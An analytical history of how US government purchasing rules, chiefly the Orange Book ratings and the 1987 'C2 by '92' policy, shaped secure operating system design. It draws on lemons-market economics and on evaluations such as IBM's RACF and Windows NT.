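# Government purchasing rules and the adoption of secure design: C2 by '92, FIPS 140, FedRAMP and the purchase of AI

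## How a purchasing rule reaches a product's design

A purchasing rule lets a government body buy or use a product only if the product has certain stated properties. The US government has used such rules to press for safer computers since the 1980s. "C2 by '92" covered operating systems, FIPS 140 covers the modules that encrypt data and hold keys, FedRAMP covers cloud services, and in 2025 and 2026 officials wrote purchase terms for AI. The rules differ greatly in what they require and who checks compliance, but they rest on much the same idea, that vendors will change what they build rather than lose a customer as large as the government. O'Reilly's *The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria*, an appendix to a computer security handbook, points out that a standard quickly becomes important when its author is also one of the biggest customers.

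Using government purchasing rules to promote secure design is worth the trouble only if ordinary customers don't already get the security they want, and there are decent reasons to think they don't.

### Why ordinary demand undersupplies security

The usual explanation starts with used cars. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof considered a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his worked model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But buyers see only the price, p. Owners will sell only if their cars are worth p or less to them, so the average car on offer has quality p/2, and a buyer values it at 0.75p. That is less than the price, however high or low the price is set, so nobody trades. Akerlof's explanation is that buyers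 judge by the average, so the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group and very little goes to the seller who provides it.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the argument to security products. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* uses a simpler market, with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart start by offering $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell for that, buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, and the price drops to $1,000. *The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, makes the same case for software in general. Vendors can claim what they like about security, but buyers have no reason to believe them and so no reason to pay extra. A vendor that spends money strengthening its code therefore doesn't get the money back. Anderson and Moore's later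 survey, *Information Security Economics*, gives the example of a user who can't tell good antivirus software from bad, and so may as well buy the $10 product as the better $20 one.

Akerlof listed some institutions that arise to deal with this: guarantees, which put the risk on the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer punish the seller by not coming back; and licensing. Guarantees and brand names do little for software security. Anderson and Moore observed in 2006 that vendors had passed most software risks on to others, and Anderson stressed the high cost of switching, which keeps many disappointed customers from leaving. That leaves something like licensing, where an outsider inspects the product and vouches for it.

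Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with cars, arguing that Akerlof's sellers know what they have, whereas sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. The post discusses a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Those companies are buyers, so the survey supports only the uncontested claim that buyers can't judge security, and the post concedes that the survey doesn't settle the matter. Anderson and Moore themselves write that in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is, which partly supports the objection.

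The dispute matters to anyone writing a purchasing rule. If vendors know how secure their products are but won't say, an attestation (the supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement) might get them to disclose it, provided that lying carries a penalty. If they don't know, the buyer learns very little from the statement, and somebody has to test the product.

Better information wouldn't solve the whole problem, because some of the harm from weak security falls on strangers. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's point that a sensible user might pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking his own hard disk, but might well not pay it to stop one that mainly attacks the website of a company such as Microsoft. Security can also lose a vendor customers. A company trying to establish an operating system needs other firms to write programs for it, and Anderson argues that mandatory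 security makes the product less valuable at that stage because it makes those firms' work harder.

### What engineers already knew

Ignorance of good design is a poor explanation for all this. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles drawn from experience, and four of them matter for the history of purchasing rules:

- **Complete mediation:** the system checks every access to every object for authority.
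- **Least privilege:** every program and every user works with the fewest privileges that the job needs.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** nobody has access unless something grants it. A mistake then tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, where the opposite default would let in an intruder whom nobody notices.
- **Economy of mechanism:** the design stays small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line, because normal use will not reveal an unwanted way in.

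Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and the principles have had mixed success since. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts least privilege among the staples of security practice but judges that simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". That is roughly what one would expect if customers can't see simplicity and won't pay for it, but it is weak evidence, because customers can't see least privilege very well either.

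### The chain from rule to security

For a purchasing rule to make anyone safer, six things have to happen in order.

1. **Requirement:** officials write down a property that products must have.
2. **Test:** someone finds out whether a given product has it.
3. **Refusal to buy:** agencies turn away products that lack it.
4. **Vendor's decision:** the vendor concludes that changing the product is cheaper than losing the sales.
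5. **Changed product:** engineers make the change in the version that customers run.
6. **Better security:** attackers succeed less often, or do less damage when they succeed.

A purchasing rule can fail to influence a product's design at any step. The requirement can specify the wrong property, or describe the right one so vaguely that any product qualifies. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), commonly called the Orange Book, was an early attempt to state security requirements precisely. It gave manufacturers a standard to build to and buyers wording for their acquisition specifications.

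Testing depends heavily on who pays for it. Anderson thought the Orange Book had one great virtue: the government both did the evaluating and relied on the results. Under the European scheme that followed, ITSEC, and its international successor, the Common Criteria, vendors paid a commercial laboratory to evaluate their products. Vendors will then shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions or charges the least. Governments licensed the laboratories, and the threat of losing the licence was supposed to keep them honest. Anderson reported that the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. That is a small sample of cases that had already gone wrong, but the incentive he describes doesn't depend on it. In a later survey, Anderson and Moore claimed that some schemes are so badly run that approved products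 are less secure than random ones.

A failed test matters only if the agency then declines to buy. Most programmes let officials grant exceptions for products that don't meet the rule. A passed test doesn't oblige anyone to use the product either. The Department of Defense stated explicitly that an evaluation rated a product in the abstract, and that a responsible official still had to approve each system for use in its own setting. Later programmes call this approval authorization, and the official who grants it accepts whatever risk remains.

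The product in use also differs from the product that was tested, because software changes constantly. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter in the third edition of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, calls it "quaint" to think that a device is secure because someone paid a laboratory $100,000 to test it five years ago.

Even a real change in a current product may achieve nothing. Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business, came with access controls, but Anderson pointed out in 2001 that they were often irrelevant because most applications either ran with administrator privileges or needed dangerously powerful system services. Common practice ignored least privilege, so a hostile or faulty program could bypass the controls.

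### Buying a feature and buying assurance

The NT example depends on the distinction in the Orange Book's preface between requirements for specific security features and requirements for assurance. A feature is something the product does, such as keeping an audit log. Assurance is the grounds for believing that the feature works as claimed. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, treats assurance as largely independent of how much a product does, how strong its mechanisms are and how easy it is to use. A product can have many security features and very little assurance that they work.

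A buyer can check a feature in an afternoon, for example by logging in, deleting a file and seeing whether the log recorded it. Assurance is much harder to check because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, someone would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all found ways for users to reach information they had no right to, even in systems where security was an important design goal.

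So the lemons argument applies more strongly to assurance than to features, because customers can at least see features and vendors can advertise them.

The difference also affects the cost of complying. A vendor can often add a feature to an existing product, but assurance usually has to be built in from the start. The Orange Book's theoretical model was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each program's attempts to reach data. It had to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested. The second and third conditions are complete mediation and economy of mechanism under other names. The Department of Defense warned that systems with security added afterwards are poorly suited to extensive analysis. A vendor with a large, tangled, successful product can't meet that kind of requirement with a patch and has to rebuild the product.

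### The vendor's decision

A vendor decides how to respond to all this mostly by arithmetic. The figures below are invented, and each is a total over the product's life.

Suppose a vendor earns $10m in profit from federal customers, and a new rule requires a feature that costs $4m to build. The vendor complies, because doing so leaves it $6m better off than giving up those customers. If the rule instead demands high assurance, and this means a $40m redesign, complying would leave the vendor $30m worse off than giving them up. It therefore refuses, and perhaps waits to see whether the agencies can do without its product.

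The vendor's $10m federal profit is at stake only if agencies enforce the rule. If the vendor expects exceptions to preserve 70% of that profit, the feature protects only $3m and isn't worth $4m. The vendor also has to count the cost of evaluation. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes Orange Book evaluation as time-consuming and costly for commercial vendors. If the full $10m were at stake, an evaluation that cost more than $6m would make even the $4m feature unprofitable.

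A change made to satisfy government buyers may or may not benefit anyone else. When it also reaches other customers, the result is a spillover. As Anderson notes, the first copy of a piece of software may cost millions and later copies very little. A vendor that has built the feature can therefore ship it to everybody for next to nothing, which favours spillovers. But doing so risks annoying the other customers, whose programs may stop working or who may dislike the extra steps. The vendor could instead make a separate government edition, which in this example costs $3m more.

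| Profit lost on other sales if everyone gets the feature | Net gain, one edition for all | Net gain, separate government edition | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 10 − 4 − 1 = $5m | 10 − 4 − 3 = $3m | Everyone gets the feature |
| $6m | 10 − 4 − 6 = $0 | 10 − 4 − 3 = $3m | Only the government gets it |

The federal profit and the cost of the feature are the same in both columns, so they don't affect the vendor's choice. The vendor compares the $3m cost of a second edition with the profit it would lose from other customers by selling only one. As long as that loss is under $3m, every customer gets the feature.

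Pricing can disrupt this. Anderson describes how software firms often sell essentially the same program at several prices, with features switched off in the cheaper versions. In the $1m case, if federal customers would pay over $2m extra for a special edition, the vendor makes more money by withholding the feature from everyone else, even though most of them wouldn't have minded having it.

From the beginning, a major goal of the Department of Defense's Computer Security Center was to get industry to make trusted systems widely available on the commercial market. The Orange Book acknowledged that many people saw such systems as serving only national security, and that as long as they did, there would not be enough consensus to motivate manufacturers.

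### Would the change have come anyway?

Suppose instead that other customers like the feature, and including it brings in $5m of additional profit from them. The vendor will then spend the $4m with or without a federal rule. An official who counted compliant products a few years later would find the feature everywhere and might well credit the rule, even though it had changed nothing. On these invented figures, the rule changes the product for everyone only when adding the feature changes the profit from other customers by an amount between a $3m loss and a $4m gain.

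Nobody outside the company sees those numbers, and the company itself may not know them well. Outsiders therefore have to judge each case by whatever comparisons the record allows, such as whether vendors with no federal customers made the same change at about the same time, or whether the vendor had announced the feature before the rule appeared. If a vendor dropped the feature once the rule lapsed, that is fairly good evidence that the vendor had kept it because of the rule. A rule may also bring forward by several years a change that was coming anyway, in which case its benefit is the value of the extra security over those years.

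## The Orange Book and its missing buyers, 1983–1990

The Department of Defense published the Orange Book in August 1983, after funding the development of secure computers for more than a decade. When computers ran one job at a time in a locked room, guards and background checks seemed to be enough. Time-sharing made security harder because it let many people use one machine at once. By 1970, the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to process classified missions on a mainframe that people without clearances also used. A Defense Science Board task force concluded that year that existing technology couldn't do this safely.

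A second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, estimated that doing without such systems cost $100m a year and proposed an $8m research programme. Under its plan, the government would write specifications once the research was finished, and contractors would bid to meet them. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's 1972 report does not discuss the commercial computer industry, which sold to a broad market and treated the government's wishes as only one input to its plans. Some senior Air Force officials thought that industry would solve any problem worth solving. The Air Force's main project, a rebuilt version of the time-sharing system Multics, collapsed in 1976 for lack of money.

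Stephen Walker, who moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, drove the change of approach. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), he wanted manufacturers to build security into their normal products and a government agency to judge how well they had done. Vendors disliked this less than building to government specifications. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* adds that the government also wanted the change because its custom-built systems were getting harder to maintain as manufacturers dropped old hardware and the people who understood the systems left.

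Walker once proposed putting the agency in the civilian National Bureau of Standards. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told him he would go to the President to stop it. The Computer Security Center opened inside the NSA in 1981. The center evaluated products for free and published a list of the results, which vendors could advertise and procurement officers could cite in their specifications.

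### What each class added

One proposal would have let developers pick security requirements from a menu to suit each application. Roger Schell, the Air Force colonel who was the Center's deputy director, opposed it. According to Schaefer, Schell argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs, so they needed a simple ranked scale that would let them require, for example, class B2 or higher for a job. The drafters agreed and borrowed the lettering from bond ratings.

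The table follows the summaries in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) and the examples in the Center's first public draft of May 1982.

| Class | What it adds in features | What it adds in assurance | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing | Nothing; the product failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Login and user-controlled access, possibly only by group | The system protects itself from its users' programs | Unix |
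| C2 | Individual login, audit records, clearing of leftover data | Little more | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control over part of the system | An informal statement of the security policy | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory access control over everything; separate operator and administrator roles | A formal policy model, a structured design, a search for hidden channels | Multics, as modified for the Air Force |
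| B3 | Security alarms and recovery procedures | A core that checks every access and is small enough to analyse | The Multics redesign abandoned in 1976 |
| A1 | Nothing | Proof that the design agrees with the policy model | Honeywell's SCOMP and several research systems |

Up to C2, users decide who may read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also applies mandatory access control, based on file labels and users' clearances. Someone with a Secret clearance can't read a Top Secret file, and a program running at Secret can't write to an Unclassified one. The ban on writing downwards guards against Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job while copying data to somewhere an uncleared person can read it. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had worked out the best-known mathematical version of these rules in the early 1970s.

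Even a system that enforces both rules can leak information. A Secret program might keep the processor busy until a particular moment, and an Unclassified program could read a message from when it got to run. Designers found that they could slow these covert channels but not remove them all, because any shared machine has something that two programs can both affect. Vendors had to look for these channels in systems rated B2 or higher.

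The 1975 design principles appear mostly in the Orange Book's higher ratings. Complete mediation and economy of mechanism become firm requirements at B3, and the 1982 draft also required thorough use of least privilege at that level. A product could qualify for C2 even if it was enormous and tangled and ran most of its code at full privilege.

A1 required the vendor to prove mathematically that the design matched the security policy, but not that the program matched the design. The drafters had planned a class A2 that would require the second proof, but dropped it as beyond the state of the art. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day. At four lines a day, the 10,000 lines in SCOMP's security core would have taken one person about ten years. Robert Boyer and J Moore, specialists in automated proof, thought it was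 nonsense to stop at the design, since nobody should trust a program because of a proof about a different document. Peter Neumann, who had led work on a provably secure operating system, answered that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that design proofs brought the earliest benefits because they exposed bad designs. I think both sides were right, because A1 was useful for finding faults but was a much weaker guarantee than the word "verified" suggests.

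### How an evaluation went

By the early 1990s an evaluation had four phases:

1. **Preliminary review.** Two or three evaluators visited the vendor and judged whether the product's basic architecture could reach the class it was aiming at.
2. **Vendor assistance.** While the vendor designed and built the product, three to five evaluators explained how they read the requirements and commented on design choices.
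3. **Design analysis.** The vendor trained a team of five to eight evaluators in the product's internals. The team wrote a report of 100 to 200 pages on how the product met each requirement, and a board of senior experts questioned them about it.
4. **Formal evaluation.** The evaluators ran the vendor's tests and added their own. From B2 they also read the code and tried to break in, and at A1 they checked the proofs. The board heard the results and the Center awarded the rating.

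The procedure ran into trouble because nobody had settled what many of the requirements meant. C2 called for access control over "named objects", such as files and programs, but it was unclear whether these included the channels that programs use to pass messages to each other, or whether a C2 system could contain objects with no access control at all. It was also unclear how much of the login and auditing applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up the disks. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and assumed they agreed about such things, but Schaefer recalls that they often gave different answers when evaluators asked them.

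So the evaluators began to treat their own rulings as case law. A ruling took from weeks to years, and until it came, any advice the evaluation team gave the vendor might prove wrong. Rulings meant to clarify requirements also tended to add new ones, which people at the Center called "criteria creep". A 1988 entry in the Center's online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which was too open-ended for a vendor to budget for.

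Documentation requirements grew in the same way. For C2 and B1 the Orange Book called for a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test records and a fairly thin description of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on extensive design documents, because without them they couldn't understand the products well enough to judge them. This was reasonable, since commercial documentation was patchy and often out of date. But some of the money vendors spent on documents helped products pass evaluation without changing them. Lipner, who spent part of this period at the computer maker Digital Equipment, says that vendors hired people to write documents for the evaluators that their own developers didn't use.

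Delay also weakened the link between the rating and what customers ran. A rating applied to one release on one set of hardware, and by the time the Center awarded it, the vendor was often selling a release several maintenance updates newer. From 1987, vendors of products up to B1 could train their own analysts to review updates, subject to the Center's audit. At B2 and above, the Center hadn't agreed on a way to do this by the time Schaefer left.

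### IBM's C1

The first published results surprised at least one vendor, IBM. The 1982 draft had named its RACF as an example of a C2 product, but RACF received only a C1 when it was evaluated in 1984. ACF2, a competing add-on, received a C2 at about the same time.

The two insiders disagree about why RACF failed. Lipner says the available documents don't give a reason, but that people at the time said RACF didn't make sure new files were free of data from deleted ones, and that IBM's engineers thought the check would slow the machine too much. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says the reason was that IBM let customers switch off the audit log to improve performance. Both are writing from memory many years later, and both reasons could be true. In either account, IBM declined to sacrifice speed for a rating, while a rival met the same requirement.

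The C1 rating also reflects well on the testing. Evaluators who were free to decide refused a C2 to RACF, a product from the dominant mainframe company, on a point that a careful reader of the criteria could have predicted. RACF remained the only product ever to receive a C1.

### The climb that stopped

The Center expected C2 to be a starting point. Vendors would get their existing products rated at C2 and quickly add labels to reach B1, which the staff called "training wheels" for mandatory access control. Meanwhile, they would build the B2 to A1 systems that the Center really cared about. The planners assumed the military would want mandatory controls everywhere and commercial customers would eventually want them too.

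Lipner counts 12 completed evaluations at C2 by 1990, some of them repeat evaluations of the same product, and three products at B1. Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems that had completed evaluation at B2 or above. Both grew out of defence projects that predated the Orange Book, so after seven years no new general-purpose system from the commercial industry had completed an evaluation at those levels. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for the PC, in the mid-1980s, but then gave it to Walker's consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

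The obstacle was B2, the first class that generally required a new design instead of additions to an existing system. A vendor had to expect enough sales to pay for the new design.

Digital Equipment expected buyers for a while. In 1981 it conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers and aimed for an A1 rating. A security kernel is a small inner operating system that holds the security functions and keeps the rest of the software from bypassing them. Researchers had a prototype running by 1984, but outside customers didn't begin full trials until late 1989. The trials went well and the developers were confident of the rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

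Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there weren't enough buyers. By then the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines. The team had left out Ethernet support to save time, and customers in the trial missed it. The kernel was also a time-sharing system, and customers had largely moved to workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but didn't believe that sales would cover the cost. Export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would probably also have interfered with sales, even to close NATO allies.

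### Who was to blame for the missing buyers?

Honeywell's experience supports Lipner's account, though he is explaining his own decision and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. SCOMP got its A1 rating in 1985, five years before Digital gave up, but Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, and Honeywell dropped the mathematical proofs.

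More broadly, Lipner argues that customers didn't want what the upper classes offered. Banks worried more about somebody altering their records than reading them, and companies outside defence had no system of clearances for the labels to enforce. Even military users struggled, and when the Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell–LaPadula rules in an email system, it found the system almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the guarantee the rules were meant to provide.

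Schaefer defends the high-assurance aim, yet he provides some of the best evidence for Lipner's view. In the late 1960s he worked with ADEPT-50, a Pentagon system that labelled each new file according to everything its author had opened in that session. Users would save their work and then find that they could no longer open it. Two decades later he and his colleagues couldn't persuade the Center's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any of the commercial products on the Center's list. Officers outside the programme seem unlikely to have accepted products that its own leaders wouldn't use.

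Schaefer lays most of the blame on the evaluations. Vendors couldn't predict what a rating would cost or how long it would take, and he says some of them cancelled projects because the hardware had gone out of date while the evaluators deliberated. This only partly fits the VAX kernel, because development took up much of the eight years Digital needed to get from the idea to a full field trial. It doesn't explain SCOMP's poor sales at all.

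Agencies often asked for high-security systems but bought few of them. According to Schaefer, plenty of contracts specified A1, often for sites where B1 would have done, and at least one demanded A2, a class that didn't exist. But when the Air Force wanted B2 or equivalent, a procurement officer found that only Multics could qualify and refused the requirement as anticompetitive. Buyers therefore had to wait for a second vendor, while vendors were waiting for firm orders. MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees described requests for proposals with strong security requirements that agencies later waived or weakened. High-security products then sold in small numbers, and vendors who had relied on the written requirements lost money. The low sales also kept prices up, which gave agencies another reason to buy something cheaper and newer.

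None of this refutes the technical case that Schell and Schaefer made for building security in from the start. In the 1970s Schell and Lipner belonged to an Air Force team that broke into operating systems to show how weak they were. When a vendor patched the holes, a new team could usually get in again within a couple of weeks, often through the patches. Schaefer later complained that commercial systems had millions of lines of highly privileged code and a steady stream of urgent fixes, as the Air Force's experience would have suggested.

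The failure of the upper classes is also weak evidence about demand for assurance, because the Orange Book never offered assurance separately from security features. A bank that wanted a small system that experts could analyse had to accept military labels too, and a vendor that had very strong evidence that its simple features worked couldn't get a high rating. Critics in Europe, particularly Britain, objected to this at the time, and the National Research Council complained that the process didn't reward security beyond the literal requirements. Schell's ladder of classes was easy for a procurement officer to use, but a buyer who disliked the labels had to stop at C2. In 1987, a federal committee made C2 the minimum class for agencies that handled national security information.

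## "C2 by '92": the requirement, its results and its successor

The NSA's Computer Security Center took up the slogan "C2 by '92" in the late 1980s, when its list of evaluated products was still short. Lipner describes the aim as creating government demand for C2 systems to give vendors a reason to get their products evaluated. The formal basis was the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, better known as NTISSP No. 200, which the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) issued on 15 July 1987. The policy is about two pages long, and its requirements are rather different from what the slogan suggests.

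### What the 1987 policy required

The policy applied to any computer system with several users if some of them were not authorized to see all the classified or sensitive unclassified information on it. It covered sensitive unclassified data throughout the executive branch, and it applied to contractors as well as agencies. This scope is broader than Lipner's description of the policy as a rule for agencies that processed national security information. The committee sent copies to the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Aviation Administration as well as to the military commands.

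These systems had to provide C2 protection within five years, by July 1992. The committee listed C2's four main features: individual login, an audit trail, limits on what each user can see, and protection of leftover data.

An agency could grant itself an exception if stronger security would be prohibitively expensive, technically unsound or harmful to operations. The responsible official had to document the reasons and what the agency would do instead, and the agency head had to keep working to make the exception unnecessary. But the committee left enforcement to the agency heads, set no time limit on exceptions and didn't require agencies to report them to anyone outside.

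The policy also contains nothing about purchasing. An agency could comply by buying an operating system with a C2 rating, buying an unrated one with the same features, or adding the features to a system it already owned. NTISSP No. 200 therefore set a requirement without providing a test for it, and didn't require agencies to reject any product.

### How the Defense Department filled the gap

The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (March 1988) turned the policy into instructions for the military. Officials had to work out which Orange Book class each system needed, based on how sensitive its data was and what clearances its users held. Any system that needed C2 or higher had to have C2's features by 1992. The directive did not cover systems whose users all had clearance and need for everything on them, or personal computers and word processors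 too simple to support internal security controls. The second exclusion probably applied to a large share of the desktop machines of 1988.

The directive was closer to a purchasing rule than the national policy was, because it required procurement specifications to state the class a system needed. But it didn't require anyone to buy a rated product. The NSA would evaluate products "as requested", and an agency could use an unlisted product with suitable features even for systems that needed more than C2. If the features would cost too much or take too long, officials could substitute other safeguards, such as a locked room. They could also seek an exception from the head of their service or agency, or from a senior official the head had appointed. Exceptions were reviewed whenever the system's authorization was, at least every three years.

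The test therefore took place locally. The official who authorized a system, a step the military called accreditation, worked for the organization that wanted to use it and needed a way to judge a system the NSA had never examined. Baker's *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, a guide published by the Center, supplied an interim method for programmes that had no suitable rated product to buy or couldn't afford to move their software onto one. An analyst would check whether the operating system protected itself from users' programs, examine each of the four features, review the documents and tests, and report the deficiencies so that the official could decide whether to accept the risk. The analyst could recommend a system despite most shortcomings, but not if it lacked an acceptable way of identifying its users.

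Baker explains that C2 assumed users trusted and cooperated with one another, and was not intended to stop anyone who deliberately tried to get round the controls. The Orange Book included what Baker calls a "grandfather clause", which let older systems and add-on packages such as RACF and ACF2 qualify without controlling everything on the machine. The guide also didn't deal specifically with connections to networks. An agency that complied in full got some protection against accidents and nosy colleagues, and a record of who had done what.

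### What happened to the number of evaluations

Vendors completed more evaluations after the policy. Lipner's yearly totals add up to 20 for 1984–1990 and 56 for 1991–1998. Vendors completed four in 1991, six in 1992 and five in 1993, then 17 in 1994, 11 in 1995 and 13 over the next three years.

So half of the later evaluations came in two years, both after the deadline. An evaluation could take years, and a vendor that reacted promptly in 1988 might not have finished until 1994, so the late dates don't show that the policy had failed. But an agency trying to meet the deadline with a rated product had limited choice, because by the end of 1992 the Center had completed only 30 evaluations, some of them of successive versions of the same product.

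The totals also hide which classes grew. Combining Lipner's count for each class over the whole period with his account of where things stood in 1990 gives this split:

| Class | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 56 |

C2 evaluations rose only modestly, from about 1.7 to 2.5 a year, even though C2 was the campaign's target. Most of the growth was in B1, which adds labels. Lipner cautions that repeat evaluations make the B1 increase look larger than it was, and that some entries are databases or network components. Several evaluations in the top three classes were of later versions of SCOMP and Secure Xenix, and he found no new projects aimed at those classes. Agencies could have used a B1 product to comply, since it has all of C2's features. But NTISSP No. 200 did not require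 labels, so the vendors who added them were presumably responding to other demand, most likely from defence customers.

Lipner has a better argument that the policy worked, and it doesn't depend on the count. Most major vendors put their standard operating system through a C2 evaluation, so a government customer would have had trouble buying an unevaluated commercial operating system. Agencies could comply without much effort. This is plausible for the market as a whole over the 1990s, but it doesn't fit the early history of Windows NT.

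### What agencies bought

There seems to be no published count of how many federal systems had the four features in July 1992. The Defense Department required its components to submit implementation plans and told the NSA to assess the overall state of security every year, but neither the plans nor the assessments would necessarily have included such a count. Rothke (2001), in *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?*, remarks in passing that most government facilities failed to implement the Rainbow Series, the set of colour-coded security guides that included the Orange Book. He gives no data, and the remark is about the whole series, not C2 in particular.

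Purchases are better evidence, and they show that the Defense Department didn't insist on a C2 rating before buying, even after the deadline. According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the department bought close to 100,000 copies of Windows NT in the three years to September 1995. NT got its C2 rating only that summer. Its users included 1,400 people on a top-secret network that served the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These purchases didn't necessarily break the policy, since an unrated product could have the required features.

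The same article has some evidence that offices were trying to improve their machines. An executive at Fischer International, which sold a PC security add-on called Watchdog, said the company had sold more than 100,000 copies to defence customers over the previous three years. That is the vendor's own figure, and the article doesn't include the customers' reasons for buying the product. But if the figure is roughly right, many defence customers were paying for protection their PCs didn't include.

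### What Windows NT's rating covered

The NSA rated Windows NT 3.5, with a particular set of updates, on two models of Compaq server. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* dates the listing to June 1995, while Route Fifty gives 31 July. The evaluators tested machines with their floppy disk drives disabled.

An intruder could start an ordinary PC of the time from a floppy disk instead of its hard drive. Windows NT then never ran, so its access controls and audit log had no effect. At a military electronics conference that spring, Robert Wainright, a security consultant, used this method to read, copy and delete protected files without leaving a trace. I-NET, a company that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) had hired to review NT, reported in June that because of this weakness NT could not provide C2's login, access control and audit features.

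The NSA told Route Fifty that no operating system could get a C2 rating unless it and its hardware prevented unauthorized booting from a floppy. Kenneth Moss, who led the evaluation effort at Microsoft, said the disabled drives had met this condition. He suggested that for everybody else, administrators would have to restrict access to the power switch, the floppy drive and the case. Security experts replied that users of C2 systems rarely took such cumbersome precautions.

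Critics also cited a May 1992 addendum to the Orange Book, which said that C2's features had to be tamperproof and impossible to compromise. They probably meant Baker's guide, which uses almost the same words. But the guide also says that C2 does not protect against deliberate attempts at circumvention. On that reading, NT deserved its C2 rating, but the rating offered little assurance against an intruder with a floppy disk.

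The evaluation also left out networking. Microsoft's guide *C2 Security* states that the rating covered the base operating system, and that the networking component was still being evaluated against a separate document, the Red Book. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* adds that the company had left out some other components to save time, not because they would have failed.

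DISA meanwhile planned to install NT on every system connected to a 6,500-node network that carried sensitive unclassified data. Its chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, had approved the installations and told Route Fifty that she didn't know of I-NET's conclusions. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," she said, and the NSA had just certified NT as a C2 system. Ratings existed largely so that officials like her wouldn't have to judge the technology themselves. But the evaluators had tested the base operating system on machines without working floppy drives, and DISA planned to run it across a large network.

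From September 1995, Microsoft told customers who needed the C2-evaluated version of NT 3.5 to order it directly from its sales office.

Windows NT 4.0 received its C2 rating on 2 December 1999, more than seven years after the deadline, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). This evaluation included networking and covered servers and workstations in six roles, both connected and stand-alone. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* lists the rest of the configuration as one service pack, one additional security patch and four models of Compaq server. The evaluators had the full source code and could ask for changes to the product during the evaluation.

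A careful buyer could conclude from this that competent people had examined one version of NT in detail and found that the required features worked. The features would probably work on another manufacturer's computer too, but the rating didn't cover other hardware or whatever a customer did to the system afterwards. Microsoft (2000) warned administrators that following its configuration checklist "does not make your installation C2-compliant". The company was less careful when it described C2 as generally acknowledged to be the highest rating that a general-purpose operating system could achieve, since Multics had reached the higher B2 rating years earlier.

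### Would vendors have added the features anyway?

In *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, Faigin credits the policy with making Windows safer. He argues that NT needed stronger security to meet "C2 by '92", and that later versions of Windows were built on NT. If he is right, the policy had a large effect outside government, because home users eventually got features that Microsoft had built partly for the government.

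Microsoft's other products give this some support. During the 1990s the company also sold Windows 95 and 98, which Rothke places in the Orange Book's lowest class. Consumers evidently bought Windows in large numbers without C2's features, so Microsoft must have added those features to NT for other customers. But those customers needn't have been federal agencies, because NT was a business product and businesses were used to logins and file permissions from Unix and mainframes.

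The mainframe record counts against the policy more directly. ACF2 had its C2 rating three years before NTISSP No. 200 existed, so the policy can't have caused vendors to invent features they were already selling. It may well have had more influence on less popular features, such as audit logs and the clearing of leftover data, which can slow a machine down. IBM had settled for a C1 on RACF to avoid that kind of slowdown. Few customers would notice if a vendor left such features out, so an outside requirement could plausibly be the reason vendors included them.

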